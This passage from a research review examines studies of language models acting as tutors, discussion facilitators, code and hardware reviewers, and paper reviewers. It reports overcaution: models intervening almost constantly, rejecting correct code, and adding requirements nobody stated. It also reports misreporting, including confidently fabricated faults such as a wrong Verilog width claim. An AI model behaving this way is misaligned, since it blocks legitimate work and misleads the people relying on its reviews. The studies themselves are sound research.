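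When teachers watched piece by piece, 25.5% of their interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% did the opposite, a net gain of 20 percentage points. By this measure, intervening on nearly everything was a good policy overall, but about one in seven of the interrupted attempts that would have succeeded on their own ended in a wrong answer.

Teachers who knew the outcome achieved a net gain of 30 points and rarely did harm. Part of the difference arose because they mostly left successful students alone, so their interventions more often addressed a wrong answer.

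Teo and colleagues also tested whether the help carried over to a new problem requiring the same skill. They gave the student the new problem along with a record of the earlier one and the teacher's message. The student's accuracy fell by 2 points in mathematics and 4 in debugging, and rose by 4 on brain teasers, which was not a significant gain. Showing it only the earlier problem and its own attempt had about the same effect. The student was a simulation, so we can learn little from these figures about how constant interruption affects a person's learning or patience.

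INT-BENCH lets a teacher intervene only once, so a model that would have interrupted five times counts the same as one that would have sent a single hint. The student also failed most of the 500 brain teasers, so only about 72 of them could reveal a false alarm.

### Facilitators that hardly ever stayed silent

A facilitator takes part in an online discussion to keep it constructive, without knowing in advance which comments will need a response. *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos, 2025) tested six openly available models as facilitators in simulated discussions. The same model played the participants and the facilitator. After each of the participants' 15 comments, the facilitator could write a message or return an empty reply.

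Every version of the facilitator's instructions included the lines "Respond only if absolutely necessary. Otherwise, remain silent." Some versions added guidance written for human facilitators, and one of these versions allowed intervention only for reasons of respect or safety, or to explain the process. Five of the six models still spoke at nearly every opportunity throughout the discussions, whichever guidance they had.

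The authors conclude that models can't decide when to intervene. Their experiment doesn't quite establish that, because it didn't measure when intervention was needed. A careful human facilitator might also have spoken often, because the authors designed the discussions to be difficult. Each one began with comments from a real argument that had escalated, each participant had a 30% chance of being a troll, and the instructions encouraged participants who weren't trolls to react to provocation.

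The interventions may also have made participants' comments less toxic. On a scale from 0 to 1, average toxicity was 0.184 without a facilitator and between 0.03 and 0.04 lower with one. Every facilitator was instructed to hold back, so we can't tell how much more the models would have spoken without that instruction.

The behavior of ordinary participants is a bigger difficulty for the pragmatic hypothesis. Tsirmpas and colleagues also let these participants stay silent, but the participants replied 97% of the time, and four of the six models never declined. They had no duty to intervene, so the facilitator role can't explain their behavior. The researchers point to the fact that developers train chat models to answer every message. Such a model may be very unlikely to return nothing at all.

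The same habit of always producing text can't explain the tutoring results, because an INT-BENCH teacher that waits still produces text by answering "No."

Qwen-32B, the one model that intervened noticeably less, fits the training explanation fairly well, since it was also the participant most willing to stay silent, replying 84% of the time. The paper suggests instead that it intervened less as a facilitator because it produced little toxic speech and so had less to respond to. Because the same model played the participants and the facilitator in each discussion, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

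### Who decides that a discussion needs help?

Tsirmpas and colleagues (2026) addressed the lack of a standard for when a discussion needs facilitation by distinguishing three definitions. Under the first, a discussion needs facilitation at the point where it would otherwise escalate. This is easy to measure, but it misses every case in which a facilitator prevented the escalation. The second definition is based on what a professional facilitator did, and the third on whether most people would judge an intervention necessary.

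The three definitions can classify the same remark differently. In the paper's example, a participant introduces himself and the facilitator answers "Thank you Joe." This is not an intervention under the first definition, because there was no threat of escalation, but it is under the second, because a facilitator spoke. People might well disagree about whether it counts under the third.

Their survey of experts and models used the human-judgment definition. The experts were computational social scientists trained in facilitators' tactics, and 721 excerpts remained after they removed malformed ones. Most experts preferred no action in most cases, and they were more confident when no action was needed. When the researchers repeated some excerpts without telling them, eight of the ten experts gave every repeated excerpt the same label as before.

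The models' extra interventions were mostly encouragement. For each excerpt, survey participants rated three responses from 1 to 5: encouraging good behavior, discouraging bad behavior and leaving things alone. In 36 excerpts, no expert agreed with the label most of the models chose. The researchers examined the five most extreme cases and found people telling stories or exchanging views without conflict. They suggest that the models treated neutral conversation as an opportunity for praise. If so, the models weren't inferring that something had gone wrong, which fits the inference about the request better than the inference about the case.

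Two features of the survey could have exaggerated the gap. The experts' guidelines included a warning that too many interventions may annoy participants, but the models' prompts, as printed, did not. Only the humans therefore had a reason to give false alarms a high weight in the threshold formula. The scoring also favored intervention. A rating of 3 or more counted as a yes, and an excerpt with a yes for both encouragement and no action counted as an intervention, so a rater that stayed near the middle of the scale would appear eager to step in.

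The researchers then compared the same six models' choices with what human facilitators had done. Each model read a comment and the three before it, taken from online forums, debates, broadcasts and story-sharing sessions, and answered 1 if it would intervene next and 0 if it wouldn't. The facilitators had spoken in about a third of the cases.

| | Share of real interventions it predicted | Share of its predictions that were right |
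|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 99% | 32% |
| Llama-8B | 68% | 31% |
| Llama-70B | 20% | 25% |
| OLMo-32B | 15% | 29% |
| Qwen-32B | 11% | 24% |
| Trained classifier | 56% | 40% |

OLMo-7B intervened almost every time. The scores of the three largest models imply that they intervened in roughly 10% to 25% of cases, less often than the human facilitators. None of the language models in the table picked the right moments more often than guessing would, which is about a third of the time. In signal detection terms, the models had almost no sensitivity and very different criteria.

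The classifier is ModernBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on examples from these collections. It did slightly better than the language models, which received no examples. A classifier's threshold can be set directly, so the researchers tried making it more cautious. It then missed many more of the real interventions, while the share of its predictions that were right hardly improved.

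The best language model scored 0.73 on the researchers' measure for silence. A program that always chose silence would have scored about 0.81, because human facilitators stayed silent in about two-thirds of cases. The scores therefore don't support the researchers' conclusion that deciding when not to facilitate is easy for models.

The paper attributes part of this poor performance to the data. A facilitator who thanks someone counts as intervening, even though the preceding comments may not show any reason for thanks. Even so, the larger models' low intervention rates are hard to reconcile with a general tendency to act. Both prompts gave the models the role of expert facilitator. The models favored intervening much more often than the experts did when asked to rate the need for encouragement and correction, but most of the larger ones usually chose not to intervene when asked for only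 a 1 or 0.

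## Do models reviewing correct code report faults that are not there?

Code review gives a more reliable measure of false alarms than online discussions, because tests can show whether a program does what it should, while experts disagree about what needs a response in a discussion. Older models rejected between a quarter and three-quarters of correct programs, even when the prompt asked only for a verdict. Some recent models rarely do this, and on certain tasks models make the opposite mistake of passing faulty code.

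### Three prompts for the same code

Jin and Chen took their tasks from three public collections. HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems, MBPP supplied more than 500 simpler ones, and QuixBugs has 40 short algorithms. The models judged the correct and buggy versions of each function separately, without running the code.

The prompts differed in how much the model had to write. The shortest asked only for a yes or no on whether the code met the requirement. A longer one also asked for a brief explanation, whatever the verdict. The most demanding asked for a verdict and, if it was no, for an explanation that cited specific lines and for a corrected function. The table gives the HumanEval results, with false alarms before the slash and misses after it.

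| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |

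GPT-4o changed the most. Moving from the shortest prompt to the fullest added 77 false alarms and caught 4 more bugs. That is worthwhile only if a missed bug does about 19 times as much harm as a needless rejection. Half the functions in this test were buggy, and with a smaller share of buggy functions, there would be even more false alarms for each extra bug caught. On MBPP, GPT-4o's false-alarm rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%.

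Jin and Chen conclude that more detailed prompts lead to more false alarms. Their main results support this for the fullest prompt, which produced more false alarms than the verdict-only prompt for every model on every benchmark. But adding only a request for an explanation raised the false-alarm rate in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in 6. With that request, Mistral rejected correct code less often on all three benchmarks, although it also missed twice as many bugs on HumanEval. Llama's false-alarm rate rose sharply when the prompt asked for an explanation, then fell slightly when the prompt also asked for a fix.

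Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Jin and Chen give a second set of figures for the fullest prompt, which serve as the baseline for a filter that tests the proposed fixes. Claude's false-alarm rate on HumanEval is 36% in one set and 46% in the other, and Gemini's is 34% and 25%. With the second set, Gemini raised no more false alarms under the fullest prompt than under the shortest. The other four models still raised more under the fullest prompt on all three benchmarks.

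The rate at which models reject correct code is also unstable. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) describes an earlier version of the study that used only correct code. GPT-4o rejected 48%, 78% and 89% of the HumanEval solutions under the three kinds of prompt, 16 to 21 percentage points more than in 2026. The prompts ranked in the same order both times, so for GPT-4o the ranking is more trustworthy than any single rate.

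All five models in the 2026 paper now have newer successors. The results describe models released in 2024 and 2025.

### The verdict comes before the explanation

All three prompts ask for the verdict first. GPT-4o writes its answer from beginning to end and doesn't reason privately beforehand, so if it followed the requested order, it answered "No" before writing the explanation or the fix. In that case, it must have rejected more code because it was asked for an explanation or a fix, not because explaining the code turned up more faults.

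The pragmatic hypothesis offers a reason, though one result counts against it. The fullest prompt gives a model two more tasks only if it answers "No". A listener could take that as a sign that the speaker expects a fault, or at least hopes for a correction. But GPT-4o's false alarms rose more when the prompt asked for an explanation (32 points) than when it also asked for a fix (15 points). The explanation prompt asks the model to explain either answer, so its wording doesn't suggest that the code is wrong.

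Jin and Chen also raise the possibility that a prompt can implicitly signal different criteria for the review. A model asked to justify itself might infer that the request calls for a stricter standard, such as best practice, without reasoning any worse. But the experiment can't show what the role of senior software engineer contributed, because the role was the same throughout.

### Reasons for rejecting correct code

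Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code by their main reason, and four categories covered 87% of them. The examples in the table are invented. They concern a function that should return the largest number in a non-empty list and does so with Python's `max`.

| Reason | Share | What a model might claim |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error: the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 48.2% | "It doesn't compare all the numbers." |
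| Added requirement: the code breaks a rule that nobody stated | 14.1% | "It should return None for an empty list." |
| Boundary error: the code is off by one or mishandles a limit | 13.2% | "It skips the last number." |
| Misread specification: the code does something other than the stated task | 11.7% | "It should return the number's position." |

The claims of logic errors often did not include an input on which the code would fail. Complaints about speed or style were rare, perhaps partly because the prompt included instructions to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints.

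A reviewer who finds nothing wrong but thinks the developer wants comments might add a requirement. The other three kinds of explanation in the table, which make up 73% of the total, are mistakes about what the code does or what the task is. A model could make such mistakes simply because it can't follow the code. The explanations are also weak evidence about motive, because the model wrote them after giving its verdict and may have been defending it.

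Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to check whether each model's explanation supported its verdict, and found 61 contradictions among GPT-4o's own answers. In 93% of these, GPT-4o had rejected the code and then argued that it was fine. These cases were at most about one in twenty of its false alarms, so when GPT-4o wrongly rejected code, it nearly always gave an argument that matched the rejection. In most of Gemini's contradictions, the model approved the code and then described a defect.

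A model can correctly reject a buggy function and still misidentify the bug. When the models rejected buggy HumanEval functions, they identified the right type of bug in only 44% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. They named the right symptom at least 96% of the time, but one of the few possible symptoms was "incorrect output", which a model can claim about any function it rejects. A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will have a low miss rate even if it fails to identify many of the bugs.

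### A correct circuit, line by line

A false alarm can look like expert knowledge. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested models on Verilog, a language in which engineers describe electronic circuits. In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected a correct module for multiplying two four-bit numbers, `mul_a` and `mul_b`. The disputed part works the way people multiply on paper:

1. The first line sets up four intermediate results, `temp[0]` to `temp[3]`, each eight bits wide.
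2. A loop then counts `i` from 0 to 3, once for each binary digit of `mul_b`.
3. Inside the loop, the code checks digit `i` of `mul_b`. If the digit is 1, `temp[i]` becomes `mul_a << i`, which is `mul_a` shifted `i` places to the left.
4. If the digit is 0, `temp[i]` becomes zero.

Suppose `mul_a` is 13, or 1101 in binary, and the last digit the loop checks is a 1. Shifting 1101 three places to the left gives 1101000, which is 104 and takes seven bits to store.

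Gemini wrongly reported that the shift would keep only four bits, so the result would be binary 1000, or 8, and the multiplier would give wrong answers. When Verilog assigns the result of such a shift to a wider destination, it first widens the number to at least the destination's size. The shift therefore keeps at least eight bits and gives the correct result, 104.

The model reported 98% confidence in its verdict. Its claim was specific, and Verilog does drop the upper bits of a shift in some other contexts. An engineer would have to know the width rule or simulate the circuit to dismiss the report.

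### Twelve reviewers of hardware code

Mahmud's benchmark has 114 specifications, each with one correct and one buggy module. In 97 pairs, the buggy module was a language model's failed attempt to write the module, and in the other 17 an engineer inserted the bug. The reviewer saw one module at a time and answered "correct", "buggy" or "abstain", followed by its confidence and a short reason. Mahmud ran the tests in November 2026.

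| Reviewer | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 15.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 2.6% |
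| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |

In total, the reviewers raised 325 false alarms and missed 59 bugs, or 5.5 false alarms for every miss. Llama made 30 of the misses. Without Llama, there were nearly ten false alarms for every miss.

Claude Haiku 5.5, at the top of the table, did not show this pattern. It missed four bugs and raised only two false alarms, one of which was arguably right. All 12 reviewers rejected that module, because its official solution disagrees with a table in the specification. Given the same instructions, GPT-4.1 rejected more than half of the correct modules and Haiku almost none, so an instruction to review code does not by itself make a model report faults that are not there.

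Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are recent models, while GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and Llama 3.3 are no longer current. Age doesn't fully explain the results, since GPT-5.4 rejected almost twice as many correct modules as the older o4-mini. One difference is that o4-mini reasons privately before it answers, which GPT-5.4 did not do in these tests. The best scores may also be somewhat inflated, because most of the designs come from a public benchmark, and a model that had seen the official solutions in training could approve them without reviewing them.

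Mahmud's instructions may have encouraged rejection. They included the sentence "Do not assume that syntactically valid code is functionally correct" but no warning against inventing faults. Every version of the single-module prompt contained that sentence, so its effect is unknown. The instructions also allowed reviewers to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, but the published counts imply that none did in the main test.

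The models raised false alarms for reasons similar to those in the Python study. They misapplied the rules of Verilog, invented requirements about timing or how a circuit should reset, and rejected legal constructs from SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module that was faulty because it reset at the wrong moment, but they objected to a legal way of declaring an output and didn't mention the reset.

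Mahmud used other models, with some human checking, to compare the reviewers' explanations with the actual defects. Overall, the reviewers identified the real defect in 94% of their correct "buggy" verdicts. Llama labeled 74% of the buggy modules as buggy but correctly explained only 41% of them.

These errors are stable across repeated answers. Mahmud asked three of the models for five answers per module, with some randomness in each, and took the majority answer. All five answers agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules, and GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate stayed at about 30%. If its false alarms had varied randomly from one answer to the next, the majority vote would have removed many of them.

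Some of the weaker models were better at telling correct code from faulty code when they saw both versions together than when they judged each separately. GPT-4.1 judged both modules correctly in only 40% of pairs when it reviewed them separately. When it saw the two side by side, it picked the correct one in both orders of presentation 62% of the time. It still answered "neither" in 40 of 228 side-by-side comparisons, although one module in every pair was correct.

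### Real bugs and injected bugs

Many benchmarks create faulty code by making one small change to a correct program, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than". Mahmud tested whether reviewers miss these injected bugs as often as real ones. For 42 of the designs, the benchmark has both a module with an injected bug and one with a real bug made by a model. The 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 injected ones (1.8%). They rejected the correct modules at almost the same rate in both tests, 22% and 21%.

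Mahmud suggests that an injected bug is often a single visible symbol out of place, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model wrote to look right. The faults in Jin and Chen's HumanEval functions are also injected, so their reviewers' very low miss rates on that benchmark might not hold for the bugs that developers and models write.

Mahmud found that six modules labelled buggy had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Reviewers who approved these modules appeared to have missed a fault, and the modules accounted for half of all apparent misses until Mahmud removed them. Benchmarks with similar errors would make reviewers look less suspicious than they are.

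### Putting the reasons first

Mahmud's standard format, like Jin and Chen's, put the verdict before the reasons. In 15 responses, the model's reasoning contradicted its verdict. For example, GPT-4.1 mini called a correct module buggy, then worked through the code and concluded that its initial assessment was wrong, but the verdict stood because the model had already written it.

Mahmud tested three models with four formats to find out how much the order of reason and verdict matters. The reason came either before or after the verdict, and it was either short or a step-by-step trace of what the circuit does. The table again lists false alarms before misses.

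| | Verdict, then short reason | Verdict, then trace | Short reason, then verdict | Trace, then verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% / 1.8% | 61.4% / 3.5% | 33.3% / 10.5% | 19.3% / 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% / 2.6% | 58.8% / 3.5% | 23.7% / 13.2% | 18.4% / 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% / 3.5% | 34.2% / 1.8% | 27.2% / 2.6% | 15.8% / 3.5% |

Asking for a trace after the verdict roughly tripled the length of the answers but did not make them more accurate on average. Moving even a short reason ahead of the verdict cut false alarms for all three models, and putting a trace there cut them further.

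The two GPT models also missed more bugs when the reasons came first. With the trace first, GPT-4.1 mini raised 40 fewer false alarms but missed 13 more bugs. Part of the change therefore came from the GPT models approving code more readily. All three models still became more accurate overall, and Gemma did so without missing any more bugs.

Mahmud chose these three models because they had gained the most from tracing the code before giving a verdict, so their results overstate the typical benefit. Tracing first made little difference for most of the stronger reviewers. Llama 3.3 raised fewer false alarms when it traced first but missed more bugs, so its accuracy was almost unchanged.

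The instruction to review, the code and the possible verdicts were the same in all four formats, yet GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate ranged from 19% to 61%. Many of its false alarms therefore depended on having to answer before working through the code. The pragmatic hypothesis might still explain why GPT-4.1 so often chose "buggy" over "correct" when it had to answer first.

Two other prompts from Jin and Chen's 2025 paper fit this finding. One had the model list each of the requirement's demands, check the code against them and then decide. The other had it describe what the program should do and what the code actually does, then compare the two. Both left out the request for a fix. GPT-4o's false alarm rate on HumanEval fell from 48% with the verdict-only prompt to 28% with the checklist and 15% with the comparison, so a longer prompt doesn't have to produce more false alarms. On MBPP, however,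 the checklist raised GPT-4o's rate from 36% to 52%. The study also included no buggy code, so it could not show whether the prompts made the model miss more bugs.

### When models pass faulty code

Models can also err by approving too much. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge about 2,700 Java and Python functions, some written by people and the rest by the same eight models. The judges are now several generations old. GPT-4-turbo was the best, and the others were GPT-3.5-turbo and smaller models from the CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder families.

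GPT-4-turbo passed 50% of the faulty Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. It was stricter in Python, passing 35% of the faulty functions and rejecting 54% of the correct ones. Its verdicts did not agree much with the tests in either language. The smallest model, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, approved about 80% of the Java functions whether or not they worked.

The prompt behind these figures asked whether the function was correct and told the model to think step by step before answering. It didn't assign the model the role of reviewer. GPT-4-turbo still rejected more than half of the correct Python functions, so a model can raise many false alarms even when it has no assigned role and reasons before answering.

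Crupi and colleagues also found that the judges underrated code written by people. Part of the reason is that all of the human-written functions passed their tests, so the judges could err only by rejecting correct code. But GPT-4-turbo's average score implies that it rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, compared with 28% of all correct Java functions, so it must have rejected correct code from models less often. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model. Problem difficulty could also contribute, because correct code from models exists only for problems that at least one of them could solve.

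A further test supports Mahmud's finding about injected bugs. The researchers took 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both approved and made two altered copies of each, one with an injected bug and one with a harmless change such as a renamed variable. Both models caught at least 88% of the injected bugs, even though GPT-4-turbo had passed half of the faulty Java functions in the main test. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless Java copies and 36% of the Python ones, despite having approved the same logic before. It might have rejected some of the originals on a second review too.

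Newer models still tend to approve. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested whether 14 models could tell if a program has a given property, such as always finishing. In one run, there were 1,069 cases in which a model passed a program that violated the property, and 148 in which it reported a violation that didn't exist. This ratio of about seven to one depends partly on how many of the programs contained violations, so it can't be compared directly with Mahmud's ratio for hardware. The models' most common mistake was overlooking the input or path that would cause the failure. They invented faults most often when checking for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one of them changes it.

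## Do models asked for weaknesses in papers and answers invent them?

Reviewers for scientific conferences usually have to fill in a box headed "Weaknesses", whatever they think of the paper, whereas a code reviewer can approve a function without comment. In one benchmark, about 4% to 16% of the flaws that automated reviewers reported were not real, depending on the system. Models have sometimes done much worse when reviewing their own answers. In a 2023 study, asking models for a review led them to replace many right answers with wrong ones.

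### What the form takes for granted

The question "What are the paper's weaknesses?" assumes that the paper has some, just as "Where did you park?" assumes that you drove. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition. A reviewer who found no weaknesses would have to reject that assumption to say so.

Asking a model for a paper's weaknesses assumes that the paper has some, which is usually true. A code-review test can use a correct function to see whether the model wrongly calls it faulty, but there is no good equivalent for papers, because few are free of weaknesses. Researchers therefore have to count the false criticisms a model makes.

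A conference uses the same form for every paper, so the form is no evidence that this paper is worse than others. It better supports the inference about the request. An empty box looks like an unfinished review, which the threshold formula counts as S, and a reviewer with two real objections may accept a weaker one as a third. Human reviewers fill in the same box, so comparing them with models can show whether the two respond differently, but not how the box affects either group.

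### Invented, trivial and overlooked flaws

Suppose a paper tests a new method on three datasets and compares it with four older methods. A model's review could include any of these hypothetical criticisms.

| Criticism | Status |
|---|---|
| "The paper doesn't compare its method with any other." | Fabricated, because the comparison is there |
| "The labels in the second figure are too small." | True but trivial |
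| "The choice of settings relied on the test data." | True and serious, but the human reviewers missed it |

Only the complaint about the missing comparison is invented. The labels really are small, though pointing that out may waste the researchers' time.

A study that only measures agreement with human reviewers can't show whether models invent weaknesses. Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *MMReview*, asked 21 models for the strengths and weaknesses of 240 papers from 17 fields, and a judge model scored how closely the answers matched human reviews. The largest models averaged 3.9 for strengths and 2.9 for weaknesses, where a higher score means a closer match. They could have scored lower on weaknesses by inventing flaws, dwelling on trivial ones or noticing real ones that the human reviewers had missed.

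### Checking the criticisms against the paper

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, checked the criticisms themselves. They ran five automated reviewing systems on 600 papers from three recent machine-learning conferences and collected the human reviews of the same papers. Their method has three steps:

1. A model splits the human and automated reviews into separate criticisms and merges those that make the same point.
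2. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the paper and marks each criticism as valid or not. It rejects hallucinations, misunderstandings and unreasonable requests.
3. The judge rates each valid criticism as critical if fixing it would take new experiments, revised proofs or different claims, and as minor if editing the text would be enough.

The judge rejected about 3.6% of the flaws reported by a system called Reviewer2 and about 16.2% of those reported by CycleReviewer, which had the highest rejection rate. This is evidence against the claim that models asked for weaknesses mostly invent them.

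However, these rates are per criticism, and a review contains several. If errors were independent, a review with ten criticisms would have a 31% chance of including at least one invalid one at Reviewer2's rate and an 83% chance at CycleReviewer's.

Phan and colleagues also report that every hallucinated flaw was minor, and that no system or human reviewer invented a fatal one. That would limit the harm, but the judge was told to rate severity only when a flaw was valid, so invalid flaws may have been labelled minor by default. The complaint about the missing comparison in the table above is false, but would be critical if true. It would be surprising if none of the 3,000 automated reviews contained a false claim of that kind.

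The percentages also depend on how well the judge recognizes an invented flaw. Fifteen senior researchers repeated its work on 25 of the papers and agreed with it on whether a flaw was valid 78% of the time. They disagreed on the other 22%, a larger share than the judge rejected for any system. Phan and colleagues call the agreement strong because the F1 score for valid flaws, which ignores flaws both sides rejected, was 0.88. But if both figures come from the same flaws, an F1 that high means the researchers and the judge almost never agreed that a flaw was invalid, so the check gives little assurance that the judge can recognize invented flaws.

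Most of the reviewing systems ran on small models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so larger models could have quite different rates.

### Real flaws that people missed

Many of the extra criticisms in *PRISM* passed the judge's check. Phan and colleagues pooled the valid flaws that any reviewer had found in a paper and measured what share of them each reviewer had reported. Reviewer2 found 64% of the critical flaws and 47% of the minor ones, compared with 31% and 25% for human reviewers. A lenient judge would exaggerate this advantage, because it would add Reviewer2's doubtful criticisms to the pool and credit Reviewer2 with finding them.

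A system called TreeReview found more of the minor flaws than human reviewers did (32%) but fewer of the critical ones (25%). About 26% of the evidence it gave concerned clarity and presentation, compared with about 10% for human reviewers.

If the form determined how much a model criticized, good and bad papers would receive similar reviews. Phan and colleagues found something similar. Human reviewers reported a larger share of the critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, by about 5 percentage points, but none of the five AI systems showed a statistically reliable difference. The researchers conclude that the systems apply the same standard regardless of a paper's merit.

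The measure doesn't quite support that conclusion. It is the share of known flaws that a reviewer found, and a system could report far fewer flaws in good papers without changing that share. Reviewer2's difference, about 6 points, was also slightly larger than the human one, and apparently wasn't statistically significant because its results varied more. Comparing the number of criticisms per review for accepted and rejected papers would be a more direct test.

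### How many weaknesses, and which ones

The number of weaknesses a model lists may depend partly on the wording of the request. In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model, review 11,560 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The baseline prompt followed the conference's standard instructions and asked for weak points and questions. The model's reviews averaged 13.5 weakness points, about twice the average of 6.9 in a human review. But each paper had about four human reviewers, who together made about 28 points.

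Yang and colleagues then wrote an "expert" prompt and used it on 600 of the papers. They still asked for weak points and questions, but put more emphasis on the importance of the research, whether the evidence supported the claims, and alternative explanations. These reviews averaged 7.6 weak points. The two averages cover different sets of papers, so the comparison is rough. The difference suggests that many of the baseline points were optional, but the model may also have combined several short complaints into one longer argument.

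The arguments did become more elaborate in the results for the 600 papers. The scale for argument depth runs from 1 (a bare claim) to 5 (a criticism that answers a possible objection).

| | Human reviewers | Baseline prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses concerning ideas, significance or limitations | 45% | 38% | 41% |
| Average argument depth | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Questions that point toward a revision | 44% | 36% | 31% |

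The expert prompt brought the model's choice of targets slightly closer to the human pattern, but it mainly made the criticisms look better argued. The questions it produced gave less guidance about what to change. Yang and colleagues did not check whether the weaknesses were true. Fabricated flaws are also harder to dismiss when they come with data and reasons, as Gemini's mistaken objection to the Verilog multiplier did.

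The figures for argument depth are less reliable than the rest because Gemma labeled reviews it had written. When people labeled 150 weaknesses, they agreed with Gemma only 65% of the time on whether a weakness included reasoning, but with another model, Qwen3-32B, 89% of the time. Most of the differences between human and baseline reviews went in the same direction when Qwen wrote the baseline reviews or did the labeling.

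*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) sorted the weaknesses listed by people and three models into 14 themes. Weak comparison with existing methods was particularly common in the models' reviews, while people more often criticized a paper's neglect of computing costs. A reviewer can nearly always name one more method that a paper should have included, so this criticism is an easy way to fill the weaknesses section of a review. It may still be fair, and its frequency alone doesn't show that it isn't.

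Models seem to complain about writing less often than people do, though such complaints would be just as convenient. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that most models did not list writing quality as a weakness, while human reviewers regularly did. TreeReview's attention to presentation may therefore come from how that system divides up the task rather than from a general habit of models.

### Accepting a false criticism from someone else

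*MMReview* also includes a "fake weakness" task. GPT-4o rewrote the strengths in human reviews as their opposites, turning "the paper is clearly written" into "the paper is unclear", and people checked the rewrites. Each model then rated whether the paper had these weaknesses. A parallel task turned real weaknesses into fake strengths.

Gao and colleagues scored the answers by their average distance from the correct rating, so zero is perfect. Given only the papers' text, the largest models averaged 1.4 on fake weaknesses and 3.4 on fake strengths. Every model did worse on fake strengths except Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose recorded error of exactly zero on both tasks looks like a mistake. These models seem to have accepted false praise more readily than false criticism, whereas a general tendency to find fault would produce the opposite.

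Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to the human reviewers when scoring whole papers, but its error of 2.3 on fake weaknesses was among the largest. It evidently accepted specific false criticisms even though it was good at judging papers overall.

The task tests whether a model will endorse a criticism that someone else supplied. A model could reject every fake weakness and still invent flaws when it had to fill in an empty box for weaknesses. It could also accept the fakes out of deference to whoever wrote them, without looking for faults itself. Some of the fakes may even be fair, since reviewers often disagree about whether a paper is clear. The average error also doesn't show what share of the fake weaknesses a model accepted.

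### Asking a model to find problems in its own answer

A model that reviews its own answer may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again with the review in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of right answers before any review, after one review and after two.

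| Model | School mathematics problems | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 75.1 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 38.1 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 91.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 79.5 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 → 88.0 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 81.5 → 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 → 43.5 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 37.5 → 36.5 |

GPT-3.5 must have changed about half of its right answers to the common-sense questions after one review, and more if it also corrected any wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in these multiple-choice questions often looked relevant enough for a model asked to reconsider to switch to them. The losses for GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo are much smaller, and less certain because each figure comes from 200 questions. A drop of 2.5 points is a net loss of five answers.

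Self-review is risky for a model that already gets most answers right. GPT-4 began with about 21 right answers to the mathematics problems for every wrong one, so a review that fixed every wrong answer would still have lowered its accuracy if it spoiled more than about 5% of the right ones.

In another version, Huang and colleagues used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, and GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions. As with the tutors who knew whether the student had succeeded, this information kept the model from interfering with correct work.

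Answering more than once isn't harmful in itself. When an earlier version of GPT-3.5 answered each mathematics problem three times and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 82.5%.

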